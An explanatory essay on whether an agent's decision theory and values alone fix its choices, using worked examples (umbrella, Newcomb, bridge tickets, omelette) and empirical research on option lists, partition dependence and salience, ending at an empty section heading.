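# Whether an agent's decisions are fixed by its decision theory plus its values

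## The claim and how to test it

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure what will result. Philosophers, economists and psychologists all work on it, and they use "agent" to mean anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces the subject back to gambling. In the 1650s Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged letters about how to divide the stakes of a game that breaks off early, and Pascal proposed giving each player the average amount they could have expected to win. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced the money in that average with a measure of its worth to the person receiving it. Most later theory builds on his version.

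In a narrower sense, *a* decision theory is a rule that ranks an agent's options, given the agent's probabilities and utilities. On a common picture of agency, an agent's decision theory in this sense and its values (the things it cares about for their own sake) together determine what it does. Much depends on whether this is true, including some arguments for cooperation between distant agents who cannot communicate. One way to test it is to start with a rule and some values, try to derive a single choice, and note anything else that is needed.

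### What a decision problem contains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. The walker has two options, to take it or to leave it. There are two states, rain and no rain, which the walker cannot control. An option and a state together give an outcome, such as ending up wet.

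We can make this a problem with an answer by adding two sets of numbers, credences and utilities. A credence is the probability an agent gives to a proposition. The walker's credence in rain, for example, is 0.6. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good the agent considers it.

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
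| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, supposing A) × U(o)

Here A is the option and the sum runs over the outcomes o. The sum is 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so the walker should take it. If the walker's credence in rain were below one half, leaving it would have the higher sum.

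The utilities represent more than an order of preference. Suppose the numbers had been 8 for dry and free, 4 for encumbered and 2 for wet. The order is unchanged, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. Someone who knew only that the walker likes freedom best and hates getting wet could not say what the walker should do. This is a reason to distinguish utility functions from values, which are what the agent cares about before anyone attaches numbers.

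### Three decision theories

The phrase "supposing A" in the formula can be read in more than one way, so every decision theory of this family must include a supposition rule, which specifies what to treat as different and what to hold fixed when the agent considers an option. The main theories differ in which rule they use.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates each option by supposing it has learned that it takes that option and updating all its credences accordingly. The best option is the one with the highest expected value under its updated credences.

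Under causal decision theory, an agent evaluates each option by supposing that it steps in and makes the option happen. Only the option's effects change, and everything else keeps its current probability. The best option is the one that causes the best results on average.

Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function that other things may also compute, such as a copy of the agent or an accurate model of it. The agent supposes that the function has a different output and that everything that depends on that output, including predictions, changes too.

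Yudkowsky and Soares proposed the last of these in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) and point out that all three are expected utility theories. The three theories agree about the umbrella because the walker's choice has no connection of any kind with the rain. They do not all agree about Newcomb's problem, published by Robert Nozick in 1969. In this problem, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and has left it empty otherwise.

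If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, an evidential agent expects 990,000 from taking one box and 11,000 from taking two, because it treats taking one box as strong evidence that the box is full. A causal agent assigns the same probability to a full box whichever option it considers, because its choice can't change what is already there, so taking two boxes always comes out 1,000 ahead. A functional agent supposes that the output of its own reasoning changes and that the prediction changes with it, so its expected utilities are again 990,000 and 11,000. Changing the supposition rule can therefore reverse a choice even when the payoffs and the facts about the predictor stay the same. The decision theory clearly matters, but it is an open question how much else affects the choice.

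### The narrow claim and the wide claim

The common picture can mean that an agent's decision theory and values alone fix its decision in a given situation (the narrow claim), or that they fix it together with the agent's credences (the wide claim).

It is easy to defend the wide claim and then assert the narrow one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard view as being that an agent's choice is "completely determined by her beliefs and desires or values", and immediately adds that this view is not uncontroversial. Because the standard view includes beliefs, it is the wide claim, with the decision rule taken for granted, and it does not support the narrow one.

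The formal definitions also support this. Yudkowsky and Soares define evidential decision theory as a function of the agent's probabilities and its observations. Causal and functional decision theory take a further input, a graph of what depends on what. None of these functions gives an output until someone fills in the probabilities. The graph also makes the wide claim somewhat wider than it looks, because "credences" now has to cover the agent's opinions about causes and, for a functional agent, its opinions about which things in the world depend on the output of its own reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out this last kind of dependence from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

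Defining "decision theory" broadly enough to make the narrow claim true also makes the claim empty. The term could cover the whole decision procedure, meaning the entire process that produces a choice, from noticing options to acting. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent's decision function broadly, as a collection of rules and methods for getting from beliefs and goals to an action, but even on that description beliefs remain an input. If the term covers the beliefs as well, the claim means only that whatever produces the choice produces the choice.

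### Summary, ideal or mechanism

The word "fix" creates a second ambiguity. The model can be read in three ways, and evidence against one reading is often not evidence against the others.

Read as a summary, the model compactly records an agent's choices. The choices maximize expected utility for some credences and some utility function, whatever goes on inside the agent. Economists often want no more than this. The encyclopedia's article on expected utility describes using the theory to predict people's choices correctly, even though it may misdescribe the psychology behind them. This kind of summary can tolerate lapses. Buchak gives the example of someone who gets up at seven on most days to run but occasionally sleeps through the alarm. It is sensible to say that this person prefers to run in the morning and sometimes fails to act on that preference.

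Taken as an ideal, the model specifies the choice that an agent *should* make, given its credences and utilities. People who choose otherwise fall short of the ideal but don't refute it. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, further distinguishes between using the ideal to judge choices and using it to guide them. Expected utility might be the right standard for judging a choice and still be a bad method for making one, if most people calculate it badly and do better with rules of thumb.

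The strongest reading is that the model describes a mechanism in which the agent has something that works as credences, something that works as utilities, and a process that combines them to produce the choice. Predicting the agent's choices correctly is not enough to establish this, because quite different processes can produce the same choices.

José Luis Bermúdez argued in *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009) that no single filled-out version of decision theory can guide action, assess it, and also explain and predict it. Part of his case concerns people who treat one outcome as two because of how it is described. If they ought not to do so, a theory that assesses their choices should count one outcome, while a theory that explains those choices has to count two. Buchak (2009) found this part of the argument mostly convincing but doubted Bermúdez's further conclusion that the theory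 therefore cannot do any of the jobs. Even without that conclusion, defenders of the model can't answer an objection about how agents actually decide by saying that the model describes how agents ideally should decide, and then go on using it to describe how they actually do.

### What the representation theorems prove

Representation theorems support the summary reading. Such a theorem starts from an agent's preferences and proves that, if they obey certain axioms, there are numbers that reproduce them.

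John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best known of these in 1944. Their options are lotteries with given chances of each prize, and they ask four things of the agent's preferences:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
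- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then putting B in A's place inside a larger lottery, with the rest unchanged, never makes that lottery worse.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale.

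The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a choice of holidays to show how utilities are derived from preferences. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 0.75.

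Leonard Savage went further in 1954 by not assuming that the agent is given the probabilities. Each of his options assigns an outcome to every state of the world, and he derived both a utility function and a single probability function from preferences over such options. The idea is that someone who would rather win a prize on heads than win the same prize on tails must think heads more likely.

None of this shows how the agent decides. Both theorems start with the agent's preferences and derive numbers from them. As Thoma stresses, this establishes that the agent *can* be represented as maximising expected utility. Other representations may fit equally well. Buchak cites Lyle Zynda's example of an agent who has exactly the preferences of an expected utility maximiser, but whose beliefs break the laws of probability and who follows a different rule.

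Such an agent isn't hard to build. It could store the square of each ordinary credence, so 0.25 where another agent has 0.5, and take the square root of each stored number before weighing the outcomes. The stored numbers for heads and tails on a fair coin add up to one half, so they are not probabilities, yet the agent makes the same choices as one that stores ordinary credences. An agent that looked up its choices in an enormous table could make the same choices too.

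Even when nobody doubts the decision rule, an agent's preferences can fail to determine its beliefs. In Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory, whose representation theorem Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s, one set of preferences can fit two probability functions that differ on which of two propositions is more likely. Savage's theory avoids this, but it requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an option that leaves the agent on a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Nobody could collect nearly that many preferences by watching what people do.

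Testing the claim can also be circular. Many decision theorists treat utility as just a convenient way to write preferences down. Thoma calls this view constructivism and contrasts it with realism, on which utility measures something psychological, usually strength of desire. A constructivist who explains an agent's choice by its utilities is relying on utilities derived from its preferences. If those preferences are just dispositions to choose, the explanation is circular. The wide claim then cannot fail for any agent whose preferences obey the axioms, so we learn nothing from finding that it holds.

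### Holding theory and values fixed

A proper test is to hold an agent's decision theory and values fixed, change one other thing, and see whether the choice changes. If it does, theory and values did not determine that choice by themselves. The values must be identified without inferring them from the choice in question, so that the model can fail the test. Testing the wide claim also requires holding the agent's credences fixed.

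*The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a 2026 essay from the LessWrong forum, lists what someone must supply before "choose the best plan" means anything. The list includes a set of available plans, a rule for turning each plan into a spread of possible outcomes, and a rule for scoring the spreads. Where decisions come in sequence, something must also relate the earlier ones to the later ones, and there must be a rule for how the agent learns from what it observes, unless the background model already settles that. A decision theory, in the sense of a ranking rule, covers how plans are turned into spreads of outcomes and how those spreads are scored. The set of plans comes from somewhere else, and apparently so does the learning rule.

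If a new factor changes an agent's choice, a defender of the model can always redescribe the case so that the factor was part of the agent's values or beliefs all along. Sometimes that redescription will be correct. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records an old worry that, with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, any preferences can be made to fit expected utility theory, which then rules nothing out. A redescription should therefore have some support besides the choice it is meant to explain.

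In a simple example, two agents can each buy a ticket that costs 40 and pays 100 if a certain bridge opens on time, but nothing if it opens late. Both agents care only about money and maximise expected money. An agent with credence p that the bridge will open on time expects to gain 100p − 40 by buying and nothing by refusing, so it buys only if p is above 0.4. The first agent's credence is 0.5, so it expects to gain 10 and buys. The second agent's credence is 0.3, so it expects to lose 10 by buying and refuses.

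The agents can share any of the three decision theories. Buying a ticket doesn't speed up construction, and no predictor has linked the bridge to the purchase, so evidential, causal and functional agents all calculate the value of a ticket in the same way. The agents make opposite choices despite having the same theory and values, so the narrow claim is false on every reading. A summary must include the agents' credences to cover both choices, each agent does exactly what the ideal requires of it, and if the model describes their mechanism, the same mechanism has run on different inputs. The example is consistent with the wide claim, which includes credences among the things that fix a decision.

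An unchanged choice is also weak evidence that a factor doesn't matter. In the example, the first agent still buys when its credence falls from 0.5 to 0.45, even though its choice depends on its credence.

The narrow claim may still hold if a body of evidence permits only one credence. In that case the agents must have seen different evidence, which counts as part of the "given situation", and they would have the same credences if they had seen the same reports from the building site. But the narrow claim then depends on a further thesis about evidence, which is not about ranking options or caring about money.

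Yudkowsky and Soares describe a stranger case, which they trace to Wolfgang Spohn, where the decision depends on the agent's credence about its own act. An evidential agent facing Newcomb's problem is already certain that it will take one box. Because it gives two-boxing a probability of zero, it cannot calculate the expected value given two-boxing, so it takes one box. If it had been certain that it would take both boxes, it would have taken both, whatever it knew about the predictor.

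The wide claim is false if something can change the choice while theory, values and credences all stay the same. The bridge ticket example, as described so far, leaves little room for that, because both agents start with the same two options, the same short list of possible events, and a number for the bridge that has already been worked out.

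## Listing the options and the possible outcomes

An agent can apply a decision theory only to options and outcomes it has already listed, and the theory doesn't supply the list. The formula for expected utility, for example, contains no method for finding either. The bridge example gave the options (buy or refuse) and the outcomes (on time or late), but someone standing at the ticket booth would have to come up with them.

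Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, gives the example of a person setting off for an appointment. Walking would make them a little late, while the bus would get them there early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. Bradley's table for this decision has two options and two states. It leaves out taking a taxi, phoning to move the appointment, and the chance that the bus breaks down. Bradley regards the standard theory as essentially correct for agents who are aware of every option and relevant possibility and can judge precisely how probable and desirable each possibility is, but the book is about agents who don't meet these conditions.

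### Options that never come to mind

Savage's best-known illustration is a cook making an omelette. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth, which may be rotten. It can go straight into the bowl, into a saucer for inspection, or into the bin. With some made-up utilities, the problem looks like this:

| | Good egg (credence 0.8) | Rotten egg (credence 0.2) | Expected utility |
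|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | six-egg omelette: 10 | no omelette: 0 | 8 |
| Saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 9 | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 7 | 8.6 |
| Bin | five-egg omelette, good egg wasted: 6 | five-egg omelette: 8 | 6.4 |

The saucer comes out best. A second cook has the same tastes, credences and decision theory, but never thinks of using a saucer. The bowl is the better of the two remaining options, so this cook puts the egg there. The cooks agree on the facts. If asked, both would say that there is a saucer on the shelf and that an egg can go in it.

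This is a problem for the wide claim. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, makes the general point that nobody can predict what a rational agent will do from its credences and utilities without also knowing its options. A defender can answer that the options are part of the "given situation", which the claim always held fixed. But the cooks are in identical kitchens with identical saucers, so the situation would have to include which options each of them has thought of. That makes the wide claim true again, but only by adding a fourth ingredient.

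The defender also cannot just use the options the agent really has. Schwarz imagines an agent who believes her options are A and B when they are actually A and C. For her, B and C both have higher expected utility than A. Recommending C would be odd because she doesn't know about it, and recommending B would be just as odd because she can't do it.

### Describing an option

Even an agent that thinks of everything it can do still has to describe each act, and the description can change which act its decision theory recommends. In Schwarz's main example, someone finds a bush and wonders whether to try a berry. The berries are blueberries, but for all this person knows they are poisonous tutsan berries. Suppose the person's credence that they are tutsan berries is 0.7, and that eating a blueberry is worth 1, being poisoned −20 and walking away 0.

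If the agent lists the option as "eat a blueberry", its expected utility is 1, which beats walking away, because supposing that the agent eats a blueberry rules out poison. If the agent lists it as "eat a berry from this bush", the same physical act has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 20 = −13.7. Both evidential and causal decision theory give the wrong answer under the first description, so switching between them doesn't fix the problem.

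The natural remedy is to describe options only in terms that the agent is sure it can make true. Few descriptions pass that test, since even a person about to raise an arm can't be completely certain that the arm still works. The descriptions must also be detailed enough to tell each available act from the others. Schwarz takes from Richard Jeffrey the case of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and the rifle, in effect choosing among thousands of slightly different postures. He could not describe these postures, let alone be certain that he could adopt them as described.

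Several philosophers, including Brian Hedden (2012), have proposed that an agent's options are decisions rather than outward acts. Someone whose arm has stopped working, for example, can still decide to raise it. According to Schwarz, Hedden holds that the decisions open to an agent do not depend on outside facts the agent may not know. Schwarz objects that they could, since a demon might watch an agent's brain and intervene as soon as a decision to turn left begins to form. Both philosophers are inclined to exclude such cases from decision theory, but Schwarz takes their mere possibility to refute Hedden's claim. The proposal also leaves the marksman's thousands of postures undistinguished, because "decide to shoot at the target" is no more specific about them than "shoot at the target".

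Schwarz's own solution borrows from robotics. A robot's options can be bare labels for its motor commands, with no descriptive content. The robot learns from experience what tends to follow each label, such as moving left with probability 0.8 and not moving with probability 0.2. Schwarz thinks we can model human choice in the same way, and says that a complete model of an agent would have to specify the internal states that the labels stand for. On this account, the list of options is a separate part of the agent, alongside its credences and utilities. Schwarz adds that a rough description is usually good enough in practice. "Eat a berry from this bush" leaves out the risk of sudden paralysis, but that risk would hardly ever change the decision.

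### Small worlds and the grand world

The agent must also describe the possible outcomes, and the difficulty is deciding how much to leave out. Savage called the limited set of states and outcomes that an agent works with a *small world*. In the *grand world*, each state specifies everything that could matter to the agent. Each small-world state combines many grand-world states, so a small-world outcome such as "win 100" is a gamble that depends on details the agent has omitted.

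An option that is best under a coarse description of the outcomes can therefore stop being best when the outcomes are divided more finely. The first agent in the bridge example had a credence of 0.5 in an on-time opening and expected to gain 10 by buying a ticket. Suppose this agent now considers whether the firm that sells the tickets will be able to pay out. It divides its 0.5 credence in an on-time opening into 0.35 for the case where the firm is solvent and 0.15 for the case where it is bankrupt. Buying now has an expected gain of 0.35 × 100 − 40 = −5. The agent should refuse, although it has received no new evidence and has not changed its mind about the bridge.

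An agent can repair the coarse table by replacing 100 with 70, the average value of a ticket if the bridge opens on time. The expected value is then 0.5 × 70 − 40, which is again −5. But only an agent that has already thought about bankruptcy knows to make this change.

A small world can also mislead an observer who infers an agent's credences from its choices. Suppose the prizes are vouchers for a café across a river, and each voucher is worth twice as much to the agent if the bridge opens on time. The agent's credence that it will is one half. The agent therefore values a bet that yields ten vouchers if the bridge opens on time twice as highly as one that yields ten vouchers if it opens late. An observer who assumes that a voucher is worth the same to the agent in both cases will infer a credence of two thirds. The agent's choices among such bets violate none of Savage's axioms. Savage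 thought that small worlds seldom mislead people in this way, but admitted that he had no practical test for telling when they do.

### Dividing up the possibilities

The way an agent divides the possibilities can also affect its credences. Suppose two agents know nothing about how work on the bridge is going, and both follow the rule of splitting credence evenly between possibilities when there is no reason to favour one.

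One agent lists "on time" and "late". It gives each a credence of 1/2 and expects to gain 10 from a ticket, so it buys. The other lists "on time" and three causes of delay: bad weather, a strike and missing steel. It gives each of the four a credence of 1/4 and expects to lose 15, so it refuses. It would have refused even with two causes of delay listed, because its credence in "on time" would have been 1/3, below the 0.4 at which the ticket breaks even.

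The wide claim is consistent with this, because the agents' credences differ by the time they choose. We can't defend the narrow claim here by appealing to a difference in evidence, because the two agents have the same evidence and the same rule for responding to it. Their credences differ only because they divide the same possibilities differently.

People rarely split their credence exactly evenly among the listed options, but the list does affect their judgments. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), studied this with diagrams that sort the possible reasons a car won't start into branches. One group of students saw six named branches (battery, fuel, other engine problems, starting system, ignition and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups each saw only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". Everyone estimated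 how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

*Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same researchers, gives the main figures. Students with the full diagram put 7.8 per cent of failures under "all other problems" and 39 per cent under starting system, ignition and mischief combined. Students whose diagram lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 per cent under "all other problems", but they put only about double the original 7.8 per cent there. Most of the missing failures went to the three causes still on the page. In a second study, people with a shortened diagram also thought it less likely that the car would fail to start at all. Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, however, reports that people who knew more about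 the subject were less biased, though they too failed to adjust fully.

The students in the car experiment were not simply drawing a sensible inference from the diagrams they saw. A defender of the narrow claim could fairly suggest that they were. The groups saw different diagrams, and a diagram is itself evidence, since a student may reasonably assume that whoever drew it included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others, that missing causes are hard to bring to mind and that it is unclear what each branch covers. They found that difficulty in bringing causes to mind was the main factor and that unclear branches added to it.

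Even a complete list of events can influence the probabilities people assign to them. Analysts often ask people for the probability of each event in such a list, and Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that the answers lean towards an even split over the listed events. They call this *partition dependence*, where a partition is a set of events that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. They suggest that people typically start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same effect when people answered with a range, in both the upper and lower limits they gave.

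A partial pull of this kind can change whether an agent buys. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.45 in an on-time opening, and each agent moves only halfway there from an even split. The agent with two possibilities moves from 0.5 to 0.475 and expects to gain 7.5 from buying, while the agent with four moves from 0.25 to 0.35 and expects to lose 5.

### Agents with different vocabularies

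The agents discussed so far could have understood one another's lists. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) model agents who may not understand one another's lists. They drop the assumption that the states and outcomes are given in the problem. An agent in their model chooses among short programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM; otherwise buy Google". Each program consists of basic actions and yes-or-no questions about the world. With n basic questions there are 2ⁿ complete sets of answers, and the agent's background assumptions rule some of these out.

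Their main condition applies to any two equally long lists of programs that lead to the same actions the same number of times, whatever the answers to the questions. The agent must not prefer every program on one list to its counterpart on the other. Blume and colleagues prove that if an agent can compare all its programs and meets a precise version of this condition, they can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which the agent maximises expected utility.

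An agent can satisfy all this and still look inconsistent to an observer. Blume and colleagues apply their model to an experiment by McNeil and colleagues (1982), who asked people to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some people read how many patients survive each treatment, for example that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the period after the operation. Others read the same outcomes as deaths, for example that 10 of the 100 die in that period. Of those who read about survivors, 18 per cent chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read about deaths. An agent whose background assumptions do not connect "90 live" with "10 die" can switch treatments in this way and still maximise expected utility over the states that it recognises.

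In another of their examples, one trader judges Google shares by their price-earnings ratio and another judges them by astrology. Neither understands the other's terms, but they can trade because both understand "buy 100 shares of Google". A test of the wide claim has to hold credences fixed, but it is hard to say what that would mean for these traders, because one has a credence about the price-earnings ratio and the other has none, high or low.

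The model's flexibility has a drawback. Blume and colleagues concede that, in the version without randomised choices, talk of beliefs and desires makes sense only if something outside their theory justifies the outcomes they have constructed. Without that justification, the old worry about redescription still applies.

Adam Bjorndahl and Joseph Halpern took the approach further in *Language-based Decisions* (2021), where even the actions are descriptions of what to bring about. There are many ways to bring about "I am at the office by nine", so the model includes a *selection function*, which represents how the agent works out what would happen. It picks the closest state that fits the description, and closeness depends on the agent's view of the world. Two agents could rank the same sentence differently because one expects a bus ride and the other a wet walk. Their *Sequential Language-based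 Decisions* (2023) extended the model to plans with several steps.

### Using the finest description

One reply is that an ideal agent would use the most detailed description possible, listing every option and every relevant difference between states. An ideal cook would think of the saucer, and an ideal ticket buyer would think of bankruptcy. If the model is only an ideal, this reply handles both cases well, because an agent with a less detailed list does worse by its own standards.

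Describing the outcomes more finely is a poor answer to the problem of the even split. "On time" can be divided as easily as "late", into on time in sunshine, on time in rain and so on. If the agent keeps dividing both sides, its credence in an on-time opening will depend on how many pieces each side has been divided into. A finer description provides neither evidence nor starting credences, and an ideal agent would need one or the other to settle the matter.

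The reply fails as an account of how people actually decide. Savage thought it ridiculous to expect a person to choose a single policy for a whole life in the light of every possible state of the world. An agent might stop listing possibilities early for lack of time, but some would be missing however long it thought. A doctor in 1700, for example, could not have listed a virus among the possible causes of a fever. *How Many Alternatives?* points out that assuming a single complete partition means assuming that we know all the possible outcomes in advance, which we often don't in diagnosis and prediction. Bradley goes further and denies that rationality requires awareness of every possibility. If Bradley is right, the finest description is not even the correct ideal for agents like us.

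An agent can admit its ignorance by adding "something else" to its list. It must then assign a probability and a utility to something it can't describe, and the students with the shortened diagrams were bad at estimating the probability. Fioretti (2009), in *Either, Or*, points to an alternative, Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence, in which an agent can know that its list is incomplete without treating whatever is missing as a separate event.

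Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), modelled what an agent does when its list of options or outcomes grows. In their model, a state specifies which outcome each act would lead to, so two acts and two outcomes make 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third outcome, there are 3² = 9 states, and it needs probabilities for the five new ones. Ordinary updating on evidence can't provide them, because it only moves probability among states the agent already recognises. Under Karni and Vierø's axioms, the agent takes the probability from the old states in proportion to how likely each was, so an old state that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely.

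The axioms don't determine how much credence to take from the old possibilities when a new one is discovered. Suppose two ticket buyers, each with a credence of 0.5 in "on time" and 0.5 in "late", discover that the city might cancel the bridge, in which case a ticket pays nothing. One gives cancellation a credence of 0.1, which leaves 0.45 for each of the old possibilities, and still expects to gain 5. The other gives it 0.3, which leaves 0.35 for each, and expects to lose 5. Both keep the old ratio between "on time" and "late". The ticket is worth buying only if the credence in cancellation is below 0.2, and the theory, values and credences that the two shared before the discovery don't determine whether it should be.

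## What the agent notices: salience and attention

Someone can know that an option exists, or know a fact about it, and still choose as if they didn't, like the cook who never thought of the saucer. Economists and psychologists discuss such cases in terms of *salience*, which is how strongly a feature or option draws attention, as distinct from how much it matters to the agent.

"Salience" covers two different effects. Sometimes an agent doesn't notice an option or a fact at all, so it plays no part in the choice. At other times the agent takes everything into account but gives extra weight to whatever stands out. The extra weight is fairly easy to include in a decision theory, but the failure to notice is much harder.

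### Options the agent overlooks

Marketing researchers call the options a buyer pays attention to the *consideration set*. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) builds a theory of choice around it. The agent in this theory ranks all the available options in one fixed order of preference, but it picks the best of those it considers, so it may miss the best one available.

Suppose a website sells three laptops for 500, 600 and 700. Overall, with price included, a buyer likes the 700 laptop best, then the 500 one, then the 600 one. The site lists the cheapest first, and the buyer looks only at the top two. With all three in stock, the buyer sees the 500 and 600 laptops and buys the 500 one. If the 600 laptop sells out, the buyer sees the 700 one and buys it instead. An economist who assumed that the buyer had seen every laptop in stock would call these choices inconsistent,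 although the buyer's preferences never changed.

Masatlioglu and colleagues put one condition on the consideration set, which is that it stays the same if an option the agent has not noticed disappears. This holds for people who read only the first page of search results and for people who don't realise they are missing anything. It usually holds for an agent that works out in advance which options are worth inspecting. Under this condition, an observer can infer that the laptop buyer noticed the 600 laptop, because the buyer's choice changed when it sold out. The buyer had chosen the 500 laptop over it, and so must prefer the 500 one.

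Without some condition of this kind, any choice is consistent with any preferences, since the agent could have ignored every other option. Even with the condition, according to lecture notes from Columbia University, the testable implications may be very weak, and an agent whose choices never reverse in this way reveals nothing about its preferences. So when two agents choose differently, an observer often can't tell from the choices whether the agents have different preferences or considered different options.

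The wide claim can account for some of these cases. A buyer who thinks the site sells only two laptops has a false belief, and beliefs are already on the claim's list of what fixes a decision. The harder cases are those where the agent has the right belief but doesn't use it.

### A tax that shoppers knew about

Most American shops display prices without sales tax and add the tax at the register. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers allow for it. For three weeks in early 2006, they added a second tag below the ordinary price tags on about 750 products, all the cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in one Northern California supermarket. The second tag repeated the price and gave the total with the 7.375 per cent tax. The price at the register stayed the same.

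Sales vary from week to week, so Chetty and colleagues compared the tagged products with other toiletries in the same aisles and with toiletries in two similar stores nearby. In the experimental store, weekly sales of the tagged products fell by 1.30 units per category (lipsticks, for example, or roll-on deodorants), while sales of the untagged ones rose by 0.84, a relative fall of 2.14. In the other two stores, sales of the same products rose by 0.06 relative to the other toiletries. Together these figures imply that the tags cut sales by 2.2 units from a base of 29, or 7.6 per cent.

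The size of the fall indicates how much of the tax shoppers had been ignoring. Chetty and colleagues estimated that a 1 per cent price rise reduced sales of such products by 1.59 per cent. The tags should have changed nothing if everyone had already been counting the tax. If everyone had been ignoring it, the tags should have acted like a 7.375 per cent price rise and cut sales by 1.59 × 7.375 = 11.7 per cent. The actual fall was about 65 per cent of that, so shoppers had on average been reacting to the tax as if it were 35 per cent of its real size.

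The shoppers already knew about the tax. Chetty and colleagues questioned 91 customers on their way into the store, and three quarters gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point. The most common answer was exactly 7.375 percent. The median customer also knew whether the tax applied for seven out of eight products. Sales of the tagged products recovered once the tags came down, which would be odd if shoppers had learned from the tags that deodorant is taxed.

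Chetty and colleagues admit that the 750 new tags in the supermarket might have put people off the aisle whatever was on them. The fall in sales could also have been chance, since about 7 per cent of thousands of imaginary interventions at other times, in other stores and on other products showed a fall at least as large. So they also looked at beer, which carries one tax that is part of the shelf price and another that shops add at the register. In their basic estimate for 1970 to 2003, a 1 per cent rise in price from the shelf tax reduced consumption by 0.87 per cent, against 0.20 per cent for the register tax. The difference was still there after three years. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, found the same underreaction in an online shopping experiment with 2,998 consumers.

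### Extra weight for what stands out

A person who attends to every payoff may still not attend to them equally. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, describe an agent that compares two options state by state. A state is salient if the two payoffs in it differ sharply, and a given difference stands out less when both payoffs are large. The gap between 0 and 20 is more striking than the gap between 1,000 and 1,020. Where the options pay x and y, one simple measure of salience is

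σ(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ)

Here θ is a positive number, for which Bordalo and colleagues suggest about 0.1. The agent ranks the states by salience, with rank 1 for the most salient, and replaces the probability p of each state s with a *decision weight*:

w(s) = δ^k(s) × p(s) / Σ δ^k(r) × p(r)

In this formula, k is a state's rank, the sum runs over all states r, and δ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one. The agent multiplies each payoff's utility by its weight and adds the results. If δ is 1, the weights equal the probabilities and the theory reduces to expected utility. The smaller δ is, the more the agent discounts states that don't stand out.

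Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 20 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. Each unit of money is worth one unit of utility, θ is 0.1 and δ is 0.7.

| | Gamble wins | Gamble loses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Gamble pays | 100 | 0 |
| Sure option pays | 20 | 20 |
| Salience | 80/120.1 = 0.67 | 20/20.1 = 0.995 |
| Rank | 2 | 1 |
| Decision weight | 0.189 | 0.811 |

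Suppose an agent can either take 20 units of utility for certain or gamble on a 25% chance of 100 units and otherwise get nothing. The gamble's expected utility is 25, so an expected utility maximiser takes it. For the salience agent, losing stands out more than winning, so it discounts the probability of winning by a factor of 0.7 relative to that of losing. After rescaling so that the two weights sum to 1, the weight on winning is 0.7 × 0.25 / (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.75) = 0.189. The gamble is therefore worth about 18.9 to this agent, so it takes the sure 20.

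The agent correctly has a credence of 0.25 in winning, as the expected utility maximiser does, and the two agents have the same utilities. A third agent, with δ at 0.8, values the gamble at 21.1 and takes it.

The value of the gamble also depends on what the agent compares it with. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that someone who names a selling price for a gamble compares it with having nothing. In that comparison, winning is the salient state, and its weight rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75) = 0.323. The agent with δ at 0.7 would therefore ask about 32 for the gamble, even though it would choose 20 over the gamble. Similarly, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people often choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one.

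### Testing salience theory

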